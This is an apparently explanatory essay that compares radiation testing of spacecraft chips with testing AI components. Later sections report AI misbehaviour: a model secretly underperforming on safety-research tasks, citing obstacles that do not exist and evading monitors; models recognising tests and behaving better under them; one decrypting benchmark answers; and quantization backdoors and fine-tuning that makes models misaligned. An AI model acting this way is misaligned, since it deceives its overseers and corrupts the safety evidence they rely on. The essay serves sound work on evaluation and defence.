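
With this method, anyone can see how much of the conclusion comes from the test and how much from the prior belief, but the belief itself has to come from elsewhere. For a chip, it can come from knowledge of the manufacturing process and of similar parts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars left open where the prior knowledge would come from, and they offer their cell-by-cell estimates as one source. A formal proof about a small network such as ACAS Xu might be another. For a large language model, an assessor would struggle to justify 90% belief in a failure probability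 of 10⁻⁵ before testing began. The method still requires test inputs that resemble those in use.

### Small rates at large scale

At 100 million queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per query means an average of 100 failures a day. To bring the average below one a day, the developer would need a failure rate under 10⁻⁸, and would need 300 million trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. OpenAI audited simulated conversations to catch new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of them. At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would appear nearly 3,000 times a day.

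With such traffic, three hundred million trials also take only three days, so a popular product soon gathers more evidence in service than any test before release could provide. But users experience the failures in the meantime, and someone has to recognise them. A memory chip's tester knows which pattern should come back, whereas a chatbot's developer relies on people or other models to judge the answers. If these judges miss half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean record supports is twice as high.

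An average can also mislead when failures are not independent. Particles strike a thousand satellites independently, so a fleet that averages 100 upsets a day will have about 100 on most days. But copies of one AI model share their weaknesses. If the failures come from a single kind of question, there may be almost none for months and then tens of thousands in a day, when a news event leads many people to ask it.

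## Keeping the tested item and the fielded item the same

A failure-rate claim describes the items tested. In total-dose work, those items almost never go into service, because a part that has absorbed its full test dose is too damaged to fly. Engineers irradiate a few parts, launch others, and rely on the two groups being alike. An AI component is a file that anyone can copy exactly, so the fielded copy can be identical to the tested one. But developers change AI components far more often than chipmakers change chips, and the people who depend on a component may not hear about the change.

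### Why last year's data may not cover this year's parts

Factories process silicon wafers in batches called wafer lots. The wafers in a lot go through the same furnaces together, so their oxides should contain similar defects and trap similar amounts of charge. In lot acceptance testing, an engineer irradiates a sample from the lot that will fly and uses the result to accept or reject the rest. *RH1021BMH-10 Precision 10 V Reference Total Ionizing Dose Test Report* records such a test for Europa Clipper's propulsion system. It covers one wafer lot of an Analog Devices voltage reference, with the date code 1430A. By the usual convention, that code means the manufacturer packaged the parts in the 30th week of 2014, ten years before the launch.

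Radiation tolerance can vary between lots with the same part number, so reusing old results to save time and money is risky. *Lot Dependency in COTS Radiation Performance* (Moreno, 2025) describes what happened when Tesat, a German maker of laser terminals for satellites, bought a commercial silicon carbide power device. The first lot survived 54 krad, enough for the mission. Tesat then tested ten more wafer lots, and none reached 30 krad. A design margin of 1.8 on the first result would not have covered the difference, and Tesat had to change its design.

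The manufacturer had adjusted its process in the same factory but had not sent customers a product change notice, because the adjustment did not affect the electrical characteristics on the data sheet. Commercial chipmakers monitor those characteristics closely, but Moreno points out that they do not control the ones that matter only under radiation.

A manufacturer's change notice is an unreliable guide to when parts need new tests. Pérez Cerdán (2025), in *Commercial GaN FETs. Radiation destructive events*, reads the European rules for single-event testing as requiring no new test unless the manufacturer announces a process change. He compared two lots of a gallium nitride transistor rated for 200 volts, using ions with an LET of 62.5. The highest safe voltage was 70 to 80 volts for one lot and 100 to 120 volts for the other. Production records did not fully explain the difference.

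Even parts from a single lot can differ in how much radiation they tolerate. Tesat received two reels of an amplifier, and the manufacturer confirmed that both came from the same assembly lot and wafer. Parts from one reel passed 100 krad, while parts from the other failed at about 21 krad, possibly because of their positions on the wafer. Moreno stresses that such variation is uncommon, so a company needs a lot of data to notice it. Tesat now tests several lots even when a part passes 100 krad the first time. For a programme that builds 25 terminals a week, it tests all the lots before production starts.

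### Heating a part before the test

A sample can also differ from the parts in service because of how it is treated after it leaves the wafer. Manufacturers remove weak chips by burn-in, running them hot, for example at 150°C for a week. Until the 1990s, they could do the radiation test before burn-in. Researchers then found that the heating changes how some parts respond to radiation.

In one experiment that Shaneyfelt describes, engineers heated some transistors at 150°C for a week, left others unheated, and irradiated both groups. At the higher doses, the threshold voltages of the heated transistors shifted further. Interface traps offset some of the positive charge trapped in the gate oxide, and the heated transistors had formed fewer of them. Their field oxides had also trapped more charge. Chips made with such transistors leak more current. In another experiment, engineers heated memory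 chips for between 24 and 802 hours. Stored data began to fail at lower doses in the chips that had been heated longer.

Manufacturers used to irradiate samples before burn-in, so the parts they qualified differed from the ones customers received, even though both came from the same lot. Method 1019 now requires them to irradiate samples after burn-in, unless they show that burn-in makes no real difference or work out a correction factor.

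Shaneyfelt calls this a step in the right direction but doubts that it is enough, because assembly and use keep heating the part. The process behind this effect has an activation energy of 0.38 electronvolts, so it runs about 17 times faster at 150°C than at 60°C. Four months of service at 60°C would then do roughly as much as another week of burn-in at 150°C. An engineer would have to account for all of that heating to find the part's response at the end of a mission.

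### The transistors on Europa Clipper

On 1 May 2024, five months before launch, the Europa Clipper project learned that transistors similar to its own had failed a radiation test at a high dose rate after passing earlier tests at the manufacturer (Pappalardo and Larson 2024, *Europa Clipper Mission Update to CAPS*). Clipper's transistors switch electrical power around the spacecraft. According to NASA, they were radiation-hardened and intended to tolerate 100 to 300 krad, but test data indicated that significantly lower doses could affect some of them under some conditions.

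NASA's *Planetary Science Advisory Committee Meeting Report* (2024) records that a defence customer doing secret work had found the problem, and that the Clipper team heard about it at a professional conference. The suspect parts came from a specific lot supplied by Infineon. By then it was late to replace anything, because the team had closed the electronics vault the previous October, as *NASA Evaluating Europa Clipper’s Ability to Withstand Radiation as Launch Nears* (2024) reports. Futurism's *Fatal Flaw*, which draws on the New York Times, reports fears that replacement could cost up to a billion dollars and take several years.

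These parts had been inspected. Infineon's screening guide lists wafer lot acceptance as a step for every grade, and the transistors had passed the military specification. NASA (2024) described the cause as a phenomenon the industry had not known about and "a newly identified gap" in the standard qualification of wafer lots. An alert went out to other users in June.

Some reports attributed the failures to an earlier change in the manufacturing process. The committee's minutes mention a process change only as Infineon's remedy after the failures were discovered, and NASA's statements that summer gave no specific cause. So this may not be a simple case of a supplier changing a part without notice, as Tesat's was.

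The project could not replace the transistors, so it studied how the weak ones would behave. It counted about 1,500 of them in 200 different circuit applications. Over four months, engineers at three centres tested transistors at high, medium and low dose rates, reviewed each circuit several times, and rated how likely it was to fail during the planned mission. According to SpaceNews, project manager Jordan Evans told reporters that the team had found sufficient margin in every circuit. NASA cleared the mission on 9 September, and it launched on 14 October.

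Much of the confidence came from annealing, the gradual disappearance of trapped charge. SpaceNews reports that the damage occurs during about one day of each 21-day orbit, which leaves the transistors about 20 days to recover. The vault receives about 150 krad over 49 Europa flybys, or very roughly 3 krad per flyby. A fast laboratory test leaves no time for recovery, so the flight should be easier on these parts than the test was.

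The team will also help the healing along by using heaters to warm the electronics of two instruments to room temperature after flybys, and by keeping the radios on for less time near closest approach. Radiation at these doses barely warms silicon, so Futurism can't be right that heat from the radiation causes the healing.

The tests at several dose rates are better evidence than the original rating, because they cover the conditions of use and the circuits that matter. But the clearance now relies on recovery for protection that a margin of 2 in the parts was supposed to provide, as McClure's budget shows. The loss of trapped charge also does not rule out rebound from interface traps. In *End-run around radiation*, David calls the launch arguably "a fingers-crossed undertaking" and lists the use of military-specification parts beyond Earth among the lessons.

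The pre-launch schedule shown by Pappalardo and Larson includes installing a "canary box", a name that suggests an early warning of damage. NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft passed 3,228 kilometres above Earth on 3 December 2026 and was in good condition. This is little evidence of how the transistors will perform at Jupiter, because they will not be exposed to its radiation until 2030.

### What a lot is for an AI component

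A trained model is a long list of numbers in a file. Its copies do not vary as chips on a wafer do, and an engineer can detect a change of even one bit with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. Testing does not wear the model out, so an engineer can test the same file that will go into service, which a radiation engineer cannot do with a chip.

Users never deal with the file of model weights alone. A language model in a product runs with standing instructions, called a system prompt, and often with tools such as a search engine. It also depends on settings that control how randomly it chooses words, filters on its answers, and the software and processors that run it. Changing any of these can change its output. The closest equivalent to a manufacturing lot is therefore the whole configuration, and a test result applies only to the configuration tested.

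Even when the model is unchanged, keeping its behavior the same takes some care. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. The first difference came at the 103rd word or word fragment, where 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical. The difference was harmless here, but a test on a quiet server does not exactly reproduce how the model behaves on a busy one.

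### Retraining from the same recipe

A developer who retrains a model with the same data and program will get a different model, because training begins with random numbers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020), examines how much this matters. A training task is underspecified when many different models satisfy it equally well, so that chance decides which one the developer gets.

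Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made in training. On the ordinary test, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so the copies looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also found that medical classifiers that read retinal photographs equally well in ordinary tests differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

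In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the early language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

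Both studies used models that are now old and small, and later evidence is less worrying. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models in five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that training generally went much the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. Tesat likewise found that most lots agreed and an occasional one did not. This is reassuring about the typical run, but a reviewer cannot know without a test that a particular run is typical. The question is hard to settle by experiment for the largest models, because training one even twice just to compare the results would be extremely expensive.

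A retrained model should therefore count as a new lot. It has to go through the stress tests again as well as the ordinary accuracy test, because the copies performed alike on the accuracy test.

### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task. It may take only minutes, and it can change the model's behavior far beyond that task. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, harmless collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from around one in twenty to nearly one in three. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new version gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the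 time, while the original almost never did.

In both experiments, retesting only on the new task would have missed the worst effect. Yet a developer who had fine-tuned a model for baggage questions would naturally retest it on baggage questions.

Compression stores a model's numbers with less precision, typically in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually check that its accuracy score has hardly changed. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that this check misses many changed answers, because some go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. If 40 answers in 1,000 change each way, the score stays the same even though 80 answers are different. An engineer who tested the original model on a list of critical questions therefore cannot assume that the compressed model would pass the same ones.

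An attacker can exploit a difference between the tested model and the fielded one. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behave normally at full precision but turn harmful once a user compresses them by a standard method. Testing the full-precision file would not reveal the harmful behavior.

Method 1019 moved the radiation test to after burn-in, the last manufacturing step known to change the result. AI components should likewise be tested after fine-tuning, compression and installation, with their final prompt and tools. Engineers took years to learn that the order of burn-in and radiation testing mattered, but there is already evidence that fine-tuning and compression can change an AI component's test results.

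### Changes to the surroundings, and changes by the vendor

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting praise of Hitler. xAI traced the posts to an update to the bot's instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. The update was separate from the underlying language model, so a checksum of the model would have matched throughout. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed failure rates showed that tools can matter just as much.

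Companies that rent a model over the internet have even less control, because the vendor can change the model without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its answers to programming problems that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. These would hardly have bothered a person reading the answer, but a program that ran the answer directly would have failed. As with Tesat's power device, the supplier could reasonably regard the changed product as equivalent even though the customer could not.

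Vendors' own tests also miss changes. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery. Later that year, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude to three faults in the systems that ran it, one of which sent requests to the wrong type of server. In its worst hour, that fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic said its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting.

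In each of these cases the behaviour changed without a deliberate redesign, much as a new software release made the A320's existing computers susceptible to upsets.

A model's task can change while its configuration stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that works on open-ended problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A model that takes a thousand steps has many more chances to do something unwanted than one that answers a single question, so results from short tasks should not be applied to long ones without new evidence.

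### A new version that responds to the stated purpose

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a change between model versions that an ordinary retest would probably have missed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* compares how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

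Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and citing obstacles that did not exist. It did not say that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to catch it. The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubt about the work, which in some cases involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but the company did not find the exact cause.

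The stated purpose of a task is a condition of use, like the voltage on a transistor. Testers would have had no reason to vary it for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a test plan inherited from that model would have left it fixed. A tester who used only the capabilities framing would have recorded 16% and overstated the new model's output on safety work by more than half. Mixing the two framings equally would have given 13%, which is inaccurate for both. A version change can therefore make a model sensitive to a new factor as well as change its score, so a retest has to include some search for new factors.

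The result also matters for anyone who uses AI to build or run safety tests. If the AI works less well because the job is a safety test, the evidence is weaker than it appears.

### Models that recognise a test

A transistor responds to radiation in the same way whether the source is a laboratory or a planet. Some other products behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test, partly from how the car was driven, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

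Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and because tests often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can recognize tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test.

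The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI using tools to carry out a task than on plain conversations. Because the models were asked directly, the scores measure how well they can recognize a test when prompted, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

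Recognition distorts a measured failure rate only if behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *a* when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate *b* when it does not, and it recognises a share *r* of the tests. The tester will measure

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

With *a* = 0.1%, *b* = 2% and *r* = 80%, the measured rate is 0.48%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the true rate is 2%, about four times higher. A million more tests of the same kind would only estimate the 0.48% more precisely.

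There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested a training method meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that these actions fell roughly 30-fold, though some serious failures remained. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often realised that their alignment was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added that realisation to the models' written reasoning, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the 30-fold figure does not show how much.

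Measured rates of test recognition in released models vary with the test. Anthropic's autumn 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo reported so many such remarks in early trials that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The next month, Anthropic described two cases in which the same model, stuck on a difficult web-search question, guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answers. All of these counts rely on what a model writes, so they miss any recognition it does not express.

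Evaluators can make tests more realistic, most directly by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations. Tests built this way contain few of the invented names and overly neat dilemmas that reveal a test to the model, though simulated tools can still reveal it. Evaluators can also intervene inside the model. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals associated with recognising artificial situations, weakened them, and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased, which gives a rough idea of how much the earlier tests had missed because the model recognised them. This method works only if the researchers have found the right signals and weakening them does no other damage.

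Another check that follows from the formula is to run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the model behaves identically, recognizing the test probably matters little for that task. If it behaves worse without the sign, the lower score is the one to report, though even that may be too good. It is more reliable to compare the rate on the bench with the rate in service, as the road measurement that caught Volkswagen did, and to treat an unexplained gap as a failure of the test.

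### When to test again

Any change that can alter an output should trigger some retesting, but a corrected comma in a prompt need not trigger a full retest. The extent should depend on what the change could affect and how much the answers change. The supplier's opinion that the product is equivalent to the tested one should not be enough to decide it. The following scheme is a judgement based on the cases above, and no standard contains it in this form.

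| Change | Least that should be repeated |
|---|---|
| Same file on another server of the same type | Checksum, and a replay of stored inputs |
| New processor type, serving software or numerical precision | Replay, comparing individual answers as well as scores, and the worst known inputs |
| New system prompt, tool or source of documents | Tests of every task that the change can reach, and the worst known inputs for the rest |
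| Fine-tuning | The full test programme, including topics unrelated to the new examples |
| Retraining, or a new model from the vendor | The full programme and a new search for worst inputs |
| Longer tasks, new users or a new purpose | A revised operational design domain, then tests of whatever is new |

Retesting after every update can be expensive because vendors may change something every week, but it is less of a burden for AI systems than for electronics. A slow test of a bipolar chip takes months, while a computer can replay thousands of stored inputs in an hour. The expensive parts are judging free-text answers and searching for new failures. A buyer who cannot afford to do these after each update should stay on a fixed version and accept updates less often.

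A reviewer can start looking for missed changes by comparing the test report with the operator's logs. The report should identify the model file by checksum or the vendor's dated version, and list the prompt, tools, settings, precision and serving software. The logs should record the same details for the system in use. If the two differ, or if either omits an item, nobody can say which configuration the evidence covers. Comparing dates is a quick check, because a prompt edited in October cannot have been part of a test in September.

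To look for changes that nobody recorded, the operator can run a stored set of inputs every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If a change alters at least 1% of the answers to typical inputs, a set of 300 independent inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer changed, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. If the model draws its words at random, the operator has to compare many answers to each input instead of looking for an exact match.

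In *Model Equality Testing*, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test of whether a service's answers have the same distribution as the original model's. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression, around 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the answers from 11 of them had a different distribution from those produced by Meta's released files. Some of these differences may have been harmless, but a customer who had tested Meta's file and then used one of the 11 services would not have been using the item tested.

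Like any small sample, a small set of stored inputs can miss rare changes. An operator would need about 30,000 inputs to reliably detect a change that affects one message in 10,000. A vendor that learned which inputs an operator replays could tune the model to them, so the operator should keep them private and replace some regularly. If a vendor offers neither a fixed version nor notice of changes, a reviewer should read the test report as a description of the service on the day of the test.

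## Limiting the harm from failures that tests miss

A beam test can show that upsets in a memory chip are rare, but not that they never happen. Radiation engineers therefore design the circuit around the chip so that a fault does little damage. Many of their protections work because a particle strikes one place at a time. A learned component's mistakes come from its input, which every redundant copy receives, so some of these protections fail for AI and others have to work for a different reason.

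### Protections around a chip

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each word of data. Each extra bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and every data bit belongs to a different combination of groups. If one bit flips, the combination of groups that no longer match their extra bits shows which one it was, and the memory flips it back. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64 and can repair one wrong bit per word, or detect two without repairing them.

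The system therefore rereads its memory at intervals and repairs single errors before a second one lands in the same word. At the storm rate of 60 errors per gigabyte per hour, the chance that any of the 125 million words gets two errors within an hour is about 1 in 70,000. If the memory went unrepaired for 1,000 hours at that rate, about 14 words would contain two errors. Both figures assume that each particle flips one bit. A single particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so chip designers assign neighbouring bits to different words.

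Daniels points out that this kind of memory does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380 also kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. When one copy didn't match the others, the software restored it from them and logged the event. The inverted copy probably helps against faults that set a whole region of memory to zeros, since three identical copies would still match after such a fault.

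Latchup needs a different remedy, because the current keeps flowing until the chip loses power. A current limiter measures the supply current, cuts the power when the current passes a threshold, and restarts the chip. The threshold is easy to choose for a chip that normally draws 100 milliamperes and draws 500 in latchup. It is harder to choose for a processor whose current varies widely with its workload, because the extra current from a small latchup can fall within the normal range. Leakage from accumulated dose also raises the current over the years, so if the threshold is too close to the starting current, the limiter will eventually shut down a chip that still works.

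Burnout can destroy a power transistor before a limiter reacts, so designers run these parts below their rated voltage, a practice called derating. They can't determine how far below from the rating alone. Pérez Cerdán compared two lots of 200-volt transistors, and the weaker lot was safe only up to 70 or 80 volts, so running it at half its rating, 100 volts, would not have protected it.

Where a computer must keep working through a fault, engineers use a majority vote among three channels. If each channel fails independently with probability *p*, the vote fails when at least two channels do, which has probability

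3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 10⁻⁴, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, over 3,000 times lower than for one channel. The calculation leaves out failures of the voter, and the result is very sensitive to anything the channels share. If one channel failure in a thousand comes from a common cause that disables all three, such as the failure of a shared power supply, these failures alone have a probability of 10⁻⁷, more than three times the original total. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

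### Programs written separately

Three copies of one image detector fail on the same images, so the vote fails as often as a single copy, with probability 10⁻⁴, and the 3,000-fold gain is lost. Three cameras at different angles would help if one lens were dirty, but not if the detector had never learned to recognise a type of runway.

One remedy is to have separate teams build the versions. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Every program passed 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

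Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The students made some of the same mistakes because they had found the same things difficult. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. The students had not copied from each other, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They tested only one small problem, and they concluded that voting may help less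 than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 language models in place of the students. The models produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common error was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

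Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times per million on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. The average would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, but voting did not remove the mistakes that many programs shared. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times, because voting removed the mistakes that only that program made.

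### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Using models trained by different companies does not make their errors independent enough for a vote to reveal them dependably. If two models miss a multiple-choice question but choose different wrong answers, a vote would produce no majority and could at least raise an alarm. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers often coincide. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

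More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and these are the models an engineer would pick for a vote. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this, because two good models that both gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

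*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so nine models carried the information of about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The correct answer here was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the errors are debatable. But differences in difficulty between the pairs explained only about 7% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one.

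Combining models does not help with questions that all of them get wrong. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A vote can only choose an answer that some model gave, so no voting rule could have scored above 94.8%. When Chen used the correlations between pairs of models to predict the share of problems that all of them would fail, the result was about 2%, so an engineer who measures only pairs may underestimate how often a large group fails together.

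For two components that fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and whose failures have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study two models that check the same claims. With both probabilities at 10⁻⁴ and a correlation of 0.26, which they measured between models of different families, the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. For a vote among three such components, the result depends on how often all three fail together, which gives a range:

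| Three components that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ | Probability that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Correlation of 0.26 between each pair | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Identical copies | 10⁻⁴ |

The middle row is an illustration, because the models in the study erred far more often than once in 10,000 and the correlation may differ for rarer failures. If the correlation is the same for rarer failures, three models are at best about four times as reliable as one.

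Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 50 is less than 80 and that 50 is more than 80. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check cannot detect cases where both accept only the false claim, so it gives a minimum for the number of shared errors.

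### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

An engineer can check whether a model's output is safe to act on, instead of asking a second model whether it is right. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the system. A much simpler monitor switches control to a simple, thoroughly checked controller if the system is about to leave the region from which that controller could still recover it. The system can then stay safe even if the complex controller has undiscovered mistakes, provided that the monitor and the simple controller work.

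For a car, the monitor might compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance needed to stop,

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 43 metres. The monitor brakes when anything solid in the car's path comes closer than that, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or something the detector cannot name.

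The monitor must get the distance from a sensor that does not depend on the learned component, or it will repeat that component's errors. The Uber test car in Tempe was a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them.

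Comparing two versions also works better when a safe fallback exists, because the system only has to detect a difference, not decide which version is right. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed for too long, since the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. The comparison would still miss a mistake that both programs made.

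A monitor's reliability has to be tested separately. If a component fails once in 10,000 uses and the monitor misses one failure in 100, harmful failures fall to one in a million uses. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one failure in 100, a tester needs about 300 independent failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. A reliable component rarely produces that many. Testers can collect failures by searching for inputs that cause them, but these may differ from the failures that occur in service.

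### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Physical sensors can measure distance and altitude, but no instrument measures whether a network can handle a given photograph or message. Developers instead use out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much an input differs from the training data. Testers grade a detector by the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

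In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors in the OpenOOD 1.5 benchmark. For networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, the better methods scored around 0.95 on images very different from the training set, such as close-ups of textures. They scored only about 0.78 on new categories that resembled the old ones.

A detector with that lower score could miss most unfamiliar images. Suppose a detector's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, and an engineer sets the alarm threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of familiar images. A detector that scores 0.95 would then catch about 75% of the unfamiliar images, and one that scores 0.78 would catch about 29%. If a runway system checked one image per approach, false alarms would also interrupt 50 of every 1,000 normal approaches.

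Detectors can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to identify claims that two models had both wrongly accepted. It scored 0.82 on the kinds of data it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on others. This type of monitor therefore works least well on unfamiliar data, where engineers most want one. Many failures also occur on familiar inputs. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to an ordinary customer question about bereavement, which even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not have flagged.

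### When there is no safe fallback

Some systems can respond to a failure by stopping, as a train can, or by handing over to a person, as a customer-service chatbot can. A spacecraft in trouble usually enters a safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. But if it interrupted the engine burn that puts it into orbit around a planet, it would fly past, so designers keep a second computer ready to finish the manoeuvre.

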